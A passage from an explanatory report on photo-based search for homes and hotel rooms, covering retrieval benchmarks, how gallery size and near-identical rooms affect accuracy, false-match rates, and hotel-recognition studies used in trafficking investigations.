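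The 29.2% and 42.0% are not directly comparable with the earlier 31.3%. All three use the same queries, distractors and measure, but they differ in the embedding model, the extra trained layer and the use of re-ranking. The table lists the main results with those differences. The second row includes a first-search score from the public leaderboard that Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues maintain.

| Embedding model | Extra trained layer | mAP, first search | mAP, re-ranked | Re-ranking method |
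| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 31.3 | 38.4 | Trained comparison of local features |
| PE-L | Yes | 33.4 | 54.4 | Vision-language model |
| DINOv3-L | No | 26.5 | 41.7 | Vision-language model |
| DINOv3-L | No | 26.5 | 42.0 | Crops of detected objects |
| DINOv3-L, resized queries | No | 29.2 | – | – |

The 29.2% is therefore an improvement, since the right baseline is 26.5% rather than 31.3%. Meivar and colleagues call it the state of the art, which is true only among methods without the extra layer. The 42.0% also starts from the ordinary search at 26.5%, so it doesn't include the gain from resizing the query.

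The vision-language results come from Tharwat, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2026), in *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval*. They gave the openly available model Qwen2.5-VL the query and one candidate at a time and asked whether exactly the same object appeared in both. The model's probability for "yes" contributed to the candidate's new score. Starting from the same DINOv3-L search, this method did almost exactly as well as the crops. Its 54.4% result came from a better first search, which put more of the right photos on the shortlist.

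### What a crop leaves out

Cropping to the object works well on ILIAS because only the object matters there. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues found that hiding everything around the object in the correct gallery photos raised the score of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, from 28.9% to 62.4%. Cropping and enlarging the object raised it to 69.4%. These are best-case results, since the team already knew where the objects were and altered only the correct photos, but they show how much the surroundings interfere with a search for an object.

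Much of the evidence useful for finding a room is in those surroundings. A tight crop of the washing machine removes the tiles and pipes, leaving a picture that could come from any home with the same model. The methods that do best on ILIAS may therefore be the wrong choice for the final comparison. A system could first use crops to find rooms with the right machine, then compare the surroundings. But if the model is common, far more rooms may match than the shortlist can hold.

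The second step would also need to compare how things are arranged, which Tharwat and colleagues' method does poorly. When they scrambled the position information that Qwen2.5-VL uses for each part of a picture, in both the query and the gallery photo, the score fell only from 54.4% to 51.6%. They conclude that the model relies mainly on appearance and makes little use of geometry. It might therefore accept a room with the right tiles and machine even if the pipes come out of the wrong side of the wall.

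The geometric check that counts inliers takes account of arrangement, but on ILIAS it raised SigLIP's score only from 28.9% to 30.5%, compared with 35.6% for a network trained to compare local features. That test stored 100 compressed local features per gallery photo, which may be too few for a small object. A tiled wall with pipes and a socket would have more points to match, so the check could be more useful for rooms than for single objects.

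Lighting could also make matching harder. Tharwat and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL performed well with small objects, clutter and partly hidden objects, but less well with strong changes in brightness. A phone picture taken with flash at night could differ strongly in brightness from an estate agent's picture taken in daylight.

### What partial pixels can carry

"Partial pixels" could mean a picture with part of the scene cut off, or one that shows the whole scene with little detail. A crop from a sharp photo keeps all the detail in the part that remains. If that part includes the edge of the machine, a row of patterned tiles and a pipe joint, it may be more useful than a blurred photo of the entire room. If it includes only the front of the machine, it can be used to identify the model and, if there are distinctive marks, perhaps the individual machine.

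A detail can identify a room only if it is visible in both photos. If the listing photo is 1,024 pixels wide and shows 3.5 metres of wall, each pixel covers about 3.4 mm. A tile 15 cm wide spans 44 pixels and a 22 mm pipe spans six, so both should be recognisable. A scratch 1 mm wide covers less than a third of a pixel and will usually disappear, so the listing photo can't be used to check whether the scratch is there, even if it shows clearly in the close-up.

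The first search often works with even less detail. One of the street systems described earlier shrinks a photo to 322 pixels and divides it into 23 patches across. With the same photo, each patch would cover about 15 cm of wall, and the pipe would be only two pixels wide. The overall colours and the tile pattern might still influence the ranking, but the pipe's exact position probably would not. A later comparison at full resolution could use that position if the right photo had reached the shortlist.

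Enlarging a small picture does not restore missing detail. AI software can make it look sharper by inventing plausible details, such as a grout line, but these are not evidence about the room. Neither is anything that software adds when it extends a cropped photo beyond its edges.

The two photos also need to show some of the same things. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues count two photos as a match only if their views overlap. If the query shows the wall behind the washing machine and the listing shows only the opposite wall, there is nothing to compare except general features such as the flooring.

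Differences in framing can also be a problem for people. Meiklejohn and colleagues matched the zoom of the face and clothing photos in their study, partly because participants might have answered "inconclusive" when comparing a close-up with a distant view. "Inconclusive" is one of the five answers in the proposed US forensic standard they tested, which runs from strong support for different sources to strong support for a common source. It would often be the right answer when comparing a close-up of an unmarked washing machine with a wide listing photo that shows the same model.

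## How the number of homes searched affects the answer

A larger gallery is more likely to contain the home in the query image. It also contains more photos of other homes, any of which might look more like the query image than the right listing photo does. The same software can therefore find a kitchen among 50,000 listing photos but fail to find it among 10 million, even though the right photo is in both galleries.

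### The chance that the right photo ranks first

*Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) describes this effect with a rule that needs only one number, x. If the query image and the best-scoring photo of the right home have a cosine similarity of 0.80, x is the probability that a distractor picked at random from the gallery's source, such as all listing photos in a country, scores above 0.80. This probability would be tiny for a room with a hand-painted mural and much larger for a plain white bathroom.

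The right photo ranks first only if every distractor scores below it. One distractor does so with probability 1 − x, two independent ones with probability (1 − x)², and N of them with probability

P(right photo ranks first) = (1 − x)^N

Each distractor also has a chance x of pushing the right photo down one place, so N distractors push it down by Nx places on average:

expected rank = 1 + Nx

The table applies both formulas to a query image for which x is one in a million. The last column gives the chance that the right photo is among the first 100 results, a typical shortlist for re-ranking.

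| Distractors (N) | Right photo first | Expected rank | Right photo in top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 95% | 1.05 | nearly 100% |
| 1 million | 37% | 2 | nearly 100% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 11 | nearly 100% |
| 100 million | practically 0% | 101 | 49% |

As more homes are searched, the right photo loses first place long before it drops off the shortlist. Meivar and Avidan roughly estimate that it stays in the top k up to N = k/x, which here is 100 million for the top 100. With 10 million distractors, a second comparison could still find the right home if the two photos share a detail that the other candidates lack.

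N is the number of photos, not homes, so 50,000 homes with 20 photos each give an N of one million. Most of those photos show other kinds of room and will rarely outscore the right photo of a laundry room, but x already accounts for this because it is an average over the whole gallery.

The result depends almost entirely on the product of N and x. If an embedding model made x ten times smaller for every query, the gallery could grow tenfold with no loss of accuracy. A blurred or badly framed query image makes x larger, so the gallery would have to be smaller to keep the same accuracy.

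### Testing the rule on 100 million photos

Meivar and Avidan tested the rule on ILIAS, the object-search test with 100 million distractors, using five embedding models. They checked whether it could predict the score on the full set from a random sample of 5 million distractors. For DINOv3-L, the mAP on the full set was 26.6%. The rule predicted 26.0% from the sample, while searching the sample alone gave 37.4%, which is far too high. Across the five models, the predictions were off by 0.5 percentage points on average and by 0.8 at most. They were about as accurate on a second set of objects and on a test with 759,000 photos of landmarks.

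Queries are difficult to predict when nothing in the sample outscores the right photo. Counting rivals would then give x = 0, which implies that the right photo would stay first in a gallery of any size. But if x is one in ten million, a sample of 5 million has a 61% chance of containing no rival, while the full 100 million would contain about ten. Meivar and Avidan therefore fit a curve to the highest scores in the sample and extend it to the right photo's score. Hydrologists use the same method to estimate the size of a 100-year flood from records that don't include one. Counting alone would have predicted 31.7% for DINOv3-L.

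They also found that using a single value of x for all queries gives a badly wrong answer. With DINOv3-L, none of the 100 million distractors outranked the best correct photo for 55% of the queries. For the other queries, x varied by a factor of about a million. Accuracy therefore falls gradually, by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in gallery size.

To see why, take an invented set of 100 query images. Fifty are so distinctive that no distractor ever outranks the right photo. The rest fall into five groups of ten, with x at one in 10,000 for the first group, one in 100,000 for the second, and so on down to one in 100 million. The right photo then comes first for about 83 queries with 100,000 distractors, 73 with a million and 63 with 10 million. Each tenfold increase in distractors lowers the count by about ten, or roughly one group.

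Face searches follow a similar pattern. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier studies. In one, which used galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, the share of correct first answers fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the gallery's size. Another found that this happens because the scores of wrong people rise as the gallery grows, while the scores of right matches stay about the same.

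A successful trial on a few thousand homes is weak evidence of how well a search of millions would work. A sample can support a prediction for the full gallery only if it is random. Meivar and Avidan warn against taking the first files in a collection, because neighbouring files often resemble each other. In a property database, the first 50,000 photos might all come from one city.

### Why near-identical homes strain the rule

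The formula for first place assumes that distractors are independent, so that one of them outscoring the right photo doesn't make the others more likely to. This is often untrue of homes. In the earlier example of 80 flats fitted out from one plan, if a photo of one flat's utility room outscores the right one, photos of the other 79 probably will too.

Suppose a million distractors come in 12,500 groups of 80, and all the photos in a group get the same score. If x is still one in a million, the right photo has a 98.8% chance of coming first, compared with 37% for independent distractors. But in the other 1.2% of cases, at least 80 photos outrank it. The expected rank is 2 either way, because averages add up whether or not the distractors are independent. Meivar and Avidan also note that near-duplicates leave the expected rank unchanged but make the actual rank vary more. The effect was small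 in their 100 million Flickr photos, but it could be much larger in a gallery of new-build flats.

If the utility rooms in the 80 flats look the same and random differences between the photos decide the order, a search with a photo from one of those flats will put the right flat first only one time in 80. Adding ten thousand cottages to the gallery would hardly change that, but removing the other 79 flats would solve the problem. The number of homes searched is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless you also know how similar the homes are.

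Twins cause the same problem in face search. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, added photos of one twin to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and then searched with photos of the other. The wrong twin very often scored above even a strict threshold that normally only one in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery would pass. The software correctly rejected some fraternal twins, mostly in pairs of different sexes.

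### When the home is not in the gallery

Everything so far assumes that the gallery contains a photo of the right home. If it doesn't, every address the search returns is wrong. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that most academic research on face identification assumes the person is in the gallery. It cites false arrests as a reason to try to predict when the person is missing from the gallery.

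NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* shows how the usual safeguard, a fixed similarity threshold, behaves as the gallery grows. The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that a comparison of two different people passes the threshold. A search for someone outside the gallery avoids a false match only if all N comparisons fall below it. The probability of at least one false match, called the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is therefore

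FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery, by the same arithmetic as in the rule for first place. If the FMR is one in a million and the person searched for isn't in the gallery, the chance of a false match is 5% in a gallery of 50,000, 63% in a gallery of a million and nearly 100% in a gallery of 10 million. When the chance is small, it is close to the gallery size times the FMR, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles it. Keeping it at 1% in a gallery of a million requires an FMR of one in 100 million.

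Face-search software can achieve very low false-match rates. In a gallery of 26.1 million images, Grother and colleagues equate a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.25% with a false match in about one of every 10 billion comparisons. But a strict threshold also rejects some correct matches, including some that rank first. With no threshold, the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches with good portraits. With a threshold that allowed one false positive per thousand searches for absent people, the two best algorithms missed between 4% and 7% of the people who were in the gallery, and all the other leading algorithms missed more than 10%. These results are from 2020 and are for mostly well-lit mugshots, so they don't predict how the software would perform on photos of rooms.

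The FPIR doesn't always rise as the gallery grows. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms don't treat a search as N separate comparisons. Some of them adjust the highest scores of non-matching people to keep the rate constant as the gallery grows. A developer of a home-search tool might be able to do something similar. This would limit false matches for homes that aren't in the gallery, but for a home that is, the right photo would still have to score higher than a growing number of photos of other homes.

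NIST also extends the formula to galleries made up of different groups, which suits homes well. The expected number of false matches is each group's size multiplied by its FMR, added up over all groups. Suppose someone searches for a flat that isn't in the gallery. The gallery has one photo each of 1,000 flats by the same developer, with an FMR of one in 10,000, and of 999,000 other homes, with an FMR of one in 100 million. The similar flats contribute 0.1 false matches per search and the other homes about 0.01, so the similar flats account for about nine tenths of the false matches even though they are only 0.1% of the gallery.

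According to Grother and colleagues, investigators who use face search to generate leads set the threshold to practically zero and have people review a long list of candidates. Systems that run too many searches for people to review the results use higher thresholds. Police looking for a victim might reasonably prefer the long list, but whenever the home isn't among those searched, the reviewers have to recognise that every candidate is wrong.

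A threshold on a single score may not be the best way to test whether a home is missing from the set searched, either. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that agreement on the top-ranked identity predicts whether a person is in the gallery more accurately than a score threshold does. A similar check might work for homes with many listing photos, but photos of identical flats could match the same wrong address just as consistently.

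### How many of the named addresses are right

How much police can trust an address depends heavily on how often the home they are looking for is in the gallery. In an invented example, a system with a threshold names the right address in 80% of searches when the home is in the gallery, a wrong one in 5% and none in 15%. When the home is absent, it names a wrong address in 10% of searches and none in 90%. The table shows the results of 1,000 searches, first with 600 of the homes in the gallery and then with 200.

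| Result | 600 homes present | 200 homes present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home present, right address | 480 | 160 |
| Home present, wrong address | 30 | 10 |
| Home present, no answer | 90 | 30 |
| Home absent, wrong address | 40 | 80 |
| Home absent, no answer | 360 | 720 |
| Total addresses named | 550 | 250 |
| Share of named addresses that are right | 87% | 64% |

In the first case, 480 of the 550 named addresses are right, or 87%. In the second, 160 of 250 are right, or 64%. The system works equally well in both cases, but in the second it receives more queries that it can't answer correctly. If only 50 of the 1,000 homes were in the gallery, the share of correct addresses would fall to 29%.

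Success in the first case can be accurately measured in three ways. The system found 80% of the homes that were in the gallery, it gave the right address in 48% of all searches, and 87% of the addresses it named were right. An officer who has been given an address needs the last figure, but a laboratory can't calculate it for real cases without knowing how often the homes in those cases appear in the gallery.

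In the second case, adding more homes to the gallery can increase both right and wrong answers. Suppose the gallery grows tenfold and covers 600 of the 1,000 homes instead of 200, but the threshold stays the same. If the new photos are independent and similar to the old ones, the chance of a false match for an absent home rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The system then names a wrong address for about 260 of the 400 absent homes. Even if the rates for homes in the gallery don't change, which is optimistic, only 480 of the 770 named addresses are right, or 62%. The system finds three times as many homes as before, but it also names 290 wrong addresses instead of 90.

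### Narrowing the search with plug sockets

If investigators know the country or city, they can search fewer homes. If x is one in a million and stays the same, cutting the gallery from 10 million photos to 500,000 would raise the chance of a correct first answer from almost zero to 61%. A smaller search also produces fewer false matches.

Plug sockets can supply such a clue. The study by Aftab and colleagues lists how many countries use each type. Suppose a gallery holds 100,000 photos from each of 100 countries. A type C socket, used in 65 countries, leaves 6.5 million photos to search, and the chance that the right one comes first is only 0.2%. Type I, used in 11 countries, leaves 1.1 million photos and a 33% chance. Type K, used in six, leaves 600,000 and a 55% chance.

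These gains are probably overestimated, because homes in the same country tend to look alike. The photos that outrank the right one may mostly come from the same country as the right one, so removing photos from other countries would make little difference. If all of them do, the right photo's rank would not change. Socket type would not help at all in a gallery that covered only one country.

Aftab and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of their hotel-room photos showed a socket. Their detector marked 3,759 possible sockets, and a second network discarded 1,393 as switches or other objects. Of the 2,366 remaining readings, 83% matched a socket type used in the hotel's country. The strict confidence setting raised this to the 96% mentioned earlier, but left readings for less than 3% of the photos.

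Misreading the socket type can do more harm than not reading it at all. If the system searches only the countries that use the type it identified, a mistake may exclude the right home, leaving the system to search for a home that isn't in the set. Investigators could reduce this risk by searching those countries first and the others later.

### Narrowing the search with a model's guess

Vision-language models can narrow the search to a much smaller area than a socket can, but many of the published figures come from outdoor photos. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) used street-view panoramas from the world's 1,000 largest cities, and *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) used mostly outdoor street views from South Korea. The newest results come from *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested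 Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol on photos from Flickr. The table gives the best result from each study and the earlier result from Shi and colleagues.

| Study | Photos | Model | Within 1 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Cheng | 300 street panoramas, all outdoor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,080 Korean street views, mostly outdoor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 ordinary photos, all outdoor | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% |
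| Jiang and colleagues | 4,536 Flickr photos of mixed subjects | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% |

The lower figures from 2026 don't mean that models have become worse, because the tests used different photos. A panorama shows the street in all directions, including any signs, while an ordinary photo may show only a hedge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three times as high on the panoramas as on the Korean street views, so the choice of photos clearly matters. GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2% of the Flickr photos within 1 km.

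None of these was a test of home interiors. The closest evidence is from Li and colleagues, whose American photos from Google Maps users included many indoor scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right state for 49.5% of these photos and the right city for 26.4%, compared with the right city for 44.1% of street scenes from around the world. In a separate statistical analysis of the street-scene set, nearly all the models were less likely to answer correctly when the setting was indoors. Basu and colleagues found that the older model GeoCLIP had trouble naming even the right continent for kitchens and toilets.

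Even an uncertain guess at a photo's location could help a search, depending on how large an area the system then searches. Suppose a gallery of 10 million photos has 500,000 within 25 km of the guess and 10,000 within 1 km, and x is one in a million throughout. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash guessed within 25 km of the true location for 58% of their outdoor photos. Searching within 25 km would put the right photo first in 61% of those cases, or 35% of all searches. Searching within 1 km would almost guarantee first place when the guess was close enough, but that happened for only 26% of the photos, so about 25% of all searches would succeed. Both success rates would probably be lower for indoor photos.

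Jiang and colleagues also found that in four of the five standard tests they examined, most test photos came from people who had other photos in the gallery. A gallery search could therefore succeed by matching a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place, which makes such tests a flawed way to compare gallery searches with these models. When they removed those photographers from the gallery for the Flickr test, the matching system GeoRanker placed only 12.1% of photos within 1 km, compared with 25.1% when they removed the same number of images mostly at random. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which doesn't use a gallery, stayed at 24.3% and moved from third place to first.

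A test of home search could have the same flaw. If the query images were professional listing photos, the system might match them to other photos by the same photographer, perhaps even from the same visit to the home. That would be much easier than matching a resident's phone picture. The system could also wrongly favour another home the photographer had worked in.

Information from outside the picture can narrow the search far more than the picture itself. Wang and colleagues added captions like those on social media to the Korean street views. A caption about everyday activities barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, but one that mentioned the place or its surroundings raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 15.9% to 56.5%, and within 20 km from 42.2% to 98.0%. In a police search, a message that mentions a neighbourhood could likewise help more than any object in the room.

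A hint can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *GeoContext* (2026), Claude Opus 5 came within 1 km of the correct location in 52.6% of trials, but the test had given it a nearby reference point. In 19.2% of trials, the model repeated that point, which was sometimes close enough to count as correct. If an investigator tells a model which neighbourhood they suspect and the model names the same one, its answer is not independent evidence that the home is there.

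## What tests on hotel rooms show

The closest published comparison to a search of homes is hotel recognition, which means identifying a hotel from a photo of one of its rooms. As in the reported use of Raven, a system compares an ordinary indoor photo, often showing only part of a room, with promotional photos of known buildings. The results show how well researchers' systems have matched rooms and what made the task easier or harder, but they do not measure Raven's performance, because Raven may use different software and a different gallery.

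### The 2019 test

*Hotels-50K* (Stylianou, Xuan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of 1,027,871 photos from 50,000 hotels around the world. Most come from travel websites such as Expedia, which supplied an average of 19.5 per hotel. Another 55,061, about 5% of the total, come from TraffickCam, a phone app that travellers use to contribute photos of their rooms to help trafficking investigations. The hotel photos in the plug-socket study came from the same collection.

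The query images were another 17,954 TraffickCam photos, taken in 5,000 of the same hotels. Nobody who took a query image had also contributed to the gallery, so the system couldn't succeed by matching two photos that one traveller took during the same stay.

The team trained a standard network with a version of the penalty rule described earlier, which pulls photos of the same place together and pushes others apart. The network turned each photo into an embedding of 256 numbers, and the system ranked the gallery photos by cosine similarity to the query photo. The top-ranked photo showed the right hotel for 8.1% of queries, and at least one of the top 100 photos showed it for 34.8%.

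A gallery photo picked at random would show the right hotel about once in 50,000 tries, so 8.1% is roughly 4,000 times better than chance, but it still means the match was wrong more than nine times out of ten. In almost two thirds of the searches, none of the 100 photos showed the right hotel.

The system was much better at naming the hotel chain, ranking the correct one first for 42.5% of queries. Many of its mistakes were therefore similarly decorated rooms in other hotels of the same chain. In one example, nearly all the top results came from the correct chain. The chain score slightly overstates the system's ability, because 27% of the test photos belong to a catch-all category for hotels outside the major chains. If that category counts as an answer, a system that always gave it would score 27%.

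### Photos with a person masked out

Investigators often mask the victim in a photo before anyone analyses it, for privacy and legal reasons. To imitate this, Stylianou and colleagues covered parts of the test photos with human silhouettes in three sizes. The largest covered up to 85% of the photo's height. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right hotel appeared among the first 1, 10 or 100 photos. The last row is for a network trained to recognise types of scene, such as beaches and car parks, but not trained on hotels.

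| Network and mask | First | First 10 | First 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on hotels, no mask | 8.1 | 17.6 | 34.8 |
| Trained on hotels, small masks | 7.1 | 16.4 | 33.1 |
| Trained on hotels, medium masks | 5.9 | 14.1 | 29.9 |
| Trained on hotels, largest masks | 4.2 | 10.5 | 24.0 |
| Trained on scene types, no mask | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The largest masks cut first-place accuracy by about half and top-100 accuracy by less than a third. Much of the useful information was evidently spread around the room, so hiding a large part of the picture still left details to match.

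While training the network, the team also rotated photos by up to 35 degrees, cropped them, changed their colours and brightness, and pasted silhouettes onto them. These changes made almost no difference to accuracy on unmasked test photos. With medium masks, which the team considers closest to those in real cases, the changes raised first-place accuracy from 3.5% to 5.9% and top-100 accuracy from 12.8% to 29.9%. The team tested all the changes together, so the results don't show how much the silhouettes alone contributed.

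The masking results are better evidence about a photo in which someone stands in front of the kitchen units than about 404 Media's example, a close-up of a washing machine. A silhouette mask tends to hide the foreground but leave the walls, curtains and bed visible around it, whereas a close-up shows one object and leaves out most of the room.

### Professional photos and travellers' photos

Hotels hire photographers to make their rooms look good, so the travel-site pictures in the collection mostly show the nicest rooms, tidy and very well lit. Travellers photograph the room they were given, often from odd angles, in dim light and with their luggage in view. A traveller's picture and a travel-site picture of the same hotel can therefore differ more in light and clutter than two travel-site pictures of different hotels.

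They can also differ in resolution. The travel-site images were 350 by 233 pixels, while the travellers' images were 1,024 by 768. Aftab and colleagues excluded the travel-site images from the socket study because the sockets were barely visible. If a picture 350 pixels wide shows 3.5 metres of wall, each pixel covers a centimetre. The 22 mm pipe from the earlier example would be about two pixels wide even before the system shrank the picture.

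Stylianou and colleagues tested how much the travellers' photos contributed by training a version of their system without them. Neither version was trained on damaged pictures. Although the travellers' photos made up only about a twentieth of the total, adding them raised first-place accuracy from 4.7% to 8.1%, top-10 accuracy from 9.6% to 18.4% and top-100 accuracy from 20.0% to 36.0%.

Travellers' photos could have helped in two ways. During training, the network is shown glossy photos and dim, cluttered ones labelled with the same hotel, and learns to ignore the differences. In the gallery, travellers' photos give a query image something similar to match. The comparison doesn't separate these effects, but a developer would need to do so to decide which photos to collect. If the benefit comes from training, a few thousand well-chosen pairs of photos might be enough for any number of buildings,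 but if it comes from the gallery, the developer needs ordinary photos of every building.

### Hotels that were new to the network

Every hotel in the 2019 test had also supplied training photos. In *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID*, Feizi, Casanova and colleagues (2022) argue that this is unrealistic. Nobody can train a network on every place where a trafficker might take a picture, and traffickers increasingly use holiday lets, which hotel collections don't include. The revised test keeps some hotels out of the training photos. It also keeps out some whole chains, because a network may otherwise learn a chain's bedspread from its other branches.

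Feizi and colleagues first removed duplicate images filed under different hotels, which reduced the number of hotels from 50,000 to 45,438. A gallery of property listings could contain the same kind of error, for example if a developer advertised several flats with pictures of one show flat. A search could then find an exact match and still return the wrong address.

They then trained a network with six methods and tested each on four sets of photos. They measured first-place accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that two photos of the same hotel get a higher similarity score than two photos of different hotels. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. This curve is not the precision-recall curve used for inlier counts. The table gives the best result in each set, in per cent, and the average number of photos per hotel.

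| Test set | Photos per hotel | AUC | Right hotel first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels used in training | 4.4 | 96.1 | 42.6 |
| New hotels from familiar chains | 21.1 | 94.3 | 72.4 |
| New hotels from new chains | 26.1 | 89.0 | 67.9 |
| New hotels, chain not recorded | 25.3 | 84.1 | 62.9 |

The AUC falls as the hotels become less familiar, but first-place accuracy is lowest for hotels that the network already knew. Feizi and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to how they built that set, with many hotels and very few photos of each. A query there has only three or four correct matches, while in the other sets it has 20 or more. The fairest comparison is between new hotels from familiar chains and new hotels from new chains, where the numbers of photos are similar. First-place accuracy drops from 72.4% for familiar chains to 67.9% for new ones, so familiarity with a chain's style helps,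 but the network can also match rooms in a style it has never seen.

The revised test is easier than the 2019 test in other ways, so scores near 70% are not directly comparable with the 8.1% of 2019. Its sets of new hotels contain fewer than 2,000 hotels each, and the query images include professional photos as well as travellers' photos. The new sets also contain all the photos of each hotel, so a query can match another picture from the same photo shoot or the same traveller's stay. The 2019 test excluded pairs from the same traveller.

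The methods also ranked differently on new chains. In a smaller collection of only travellers' photos, the method with the best AUC for familiar hotels came fourth for new chains. A developer who compared methods only on familiar buildings might therefore choose the wrong one for new ones.

In the revised test, the gallery always includes photos of the right hotel, even though the network never trained on that hotel. The 2019 test and the contest described next also guarantee that the right hotel is in the gallery, so none of the three measures how often a system would name a wrong hotel when the right one is absent.

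### Later gains

Two years after the original collection, a team that again included Stylianou released a smaller one for a public contest. *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* (Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues, 2021) describes 97,527 training photos from 7,770 hotels and 12,400 test photos, all taken by travellers. As in 2019, different people took the training and test photos.

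They tried several training methods to give contestants a baseline. A triplet method related to the one used in 2019 ranked the right hotel first for 12.2% of queries. A better method of the same general kind, already trained on the larger collection, reached 36.0%. The best result, 49.3%, came from training the network as a classifier with a separate output for each hotel. The classifier ranked the right hotel in the top 100 for 84.8% of queries.

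Kamath and colleagues doubt that the classifier could work at full scale. It needs one output per hotel, and they consider the world's more than half a million hotels too many for that. The developer might also have to retrain it whenever a new hotel was added. A search of homes would face the same problems, with far more addresses and new listings every day. Embedding methods avoid these problems because adding a building only requires computing embeddings for its photos.

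Contestants did better than the organisers' baseline classifier, which scored 55.1%. According to *kaggle hotel id 2021*, one entrant's account of the contest, a combination of several networks scored 74.5% on the same measure, while the best single network scored 69.6%. The entrant multiplied the networks' similarity scores, so a hotel ranked high only if it scored well with most of the networks.

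That measure, MAP@5, gives full credit if the right hotel comes first, half if it comes second, a third if it comes third, and so on down to a fifth for fifth place. A score of 74.5% could mean that the right hotel came first for 74.5% of queries and missed the top five for the rest. It could also mean that the right hotel came first for only 49% of queries and second for all the others (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 ≈ 0.745).

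Some later systems compare objects instead of whole rooms. Stylianou, Brachman and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications*, show two rooms from different hotels that look alike until one compares the lamps, chairs and dressers. Their system works in four steps:

1. It divides the photo into patches and assigns each patch to the object that fills most of it.
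2. It averages the features of each object's patches, giving one embedding per object.
3. It compares each object with a database of objects from known hotels, and each one votes for a hotel.
4. It names the hotel with the most votes.

This raised accuracy from 55.1% for the whole image to 58.3%. The paper reports an improvement of "over 11%", but the increase in its figures is 3.2 percentage points, or about 6% in relative terms.

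A much larger gain came on data from the 2022 contest. The task was again to name the hotel in TraffickCam photos using a gallery of known hotels, according to *hotel id for human trafficking* by Stylianou, Kamath and colleagues. Bhavanasi and Stylianou's *Hotel Recognition Using Object Ensembles* (2023) describes a system that trained a separate model for each type of object and chose among 3,110 hotels. Aftab and colleagues report that its first choice was correct nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a conventional whole-image method. Because both scores are for the same data, the difference of nearly 20 points is better evidence that using objects helps than the 80% is of how well the system recognizes hotels in general.

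AI agents can now run such a search with ordinary web tools. In an example in *Neos* (2026), an agent received two photos of a hotel room and its kitchenette and had to name "this hotel in Los Angeles". It ran a reverse image search, which suggested several Residence Inn hotels. It then compared the shelves, cabinets, dishwasher and wall pattern in one photo with pictures of a particular branch. It also enlarged the television in the other photo and found the word "Bonvoy", Marriott's loyalty scheme, which supported the match because Residence Inn belongs to Marriott. The agent answered "Residence Inn by Marriott Marina del Rey".

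This example shows how weak clues can add up, but it is a single case, and the question already included the city. The reference answer was only "Residence Inn", so the example confirms the chain but not the branch. The word on the television would fit any Marriott hotel.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

The published figures range from 8% in 2019 to 80% in 2023, but the table shows why it would be misleading to read them as steady progress.

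| Test | Hotels | Measure | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels-50K (2019) | 50,000 | Right hotel first | 8.1% |
| Hotel-ID 2021, organisers' classifier | 7,770 | Right hotel first | 49.3% |
| Hotel-ID 2021, one contestant | 7,770 | MAP@5 | 74.5% |
| Revised Hotels-50K (2022), new chains | 1,365 | Right hotel first | 67.9% |
| Hotel-ID 2022, object models | 3,110 | Right hotel first | Nearly 80% |

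The tests with high scores have far fewer hotels to confuse with the right one. The type of photo also matters. In the 2019 test, systems had to match travellers' photos to a gallery that was about 95% professional photos, while in the 2021 contest both the query photos and the gallery came from travellers. The networks also improved over those years, and nobody can say how much each cause contributes to the difference in scores without running one system on all the tests.

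A triplet method scored 8.1% in 2019. A similar one, used as a baseline in 2021, scored 12.2%, while the classifier scored 49.3% on the same 2021 photos. This rough comparison suggests that better training accounts for much of the improvement, although the two triplet methods also learned from different amounts of data.

Scores reported for the same dataset may come from different tests. Aftab and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Herrmann and colleagues that used only colour features on Hotels-50K and reported more than 95% accuracy within the first 50 results. The trained network from 2019 found the right hotel within the first 100 results for 34.8% of test photos. Simple colour measurements are unlikely to be that much better, so the later study probably used a smaller or easier selection of photos.

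### From hotels to homes

None of these tests used private homes, so any conclusions about property listings are inferences. Some of the lessons probably carry over. Estate agents' photos are tidy, bright and taken with a wide lens from the doorway, like travel-site photos, while residents' phone pictures resemble travellers'. A system trained only on listings would therefore probably lose accuracy on real query images, as the 2019 system did without travellers' photos. There is no obvious equivalent of TraffickCam to supply phone pictures of homes, though some landlords advertise with their own phone photos, which might help.

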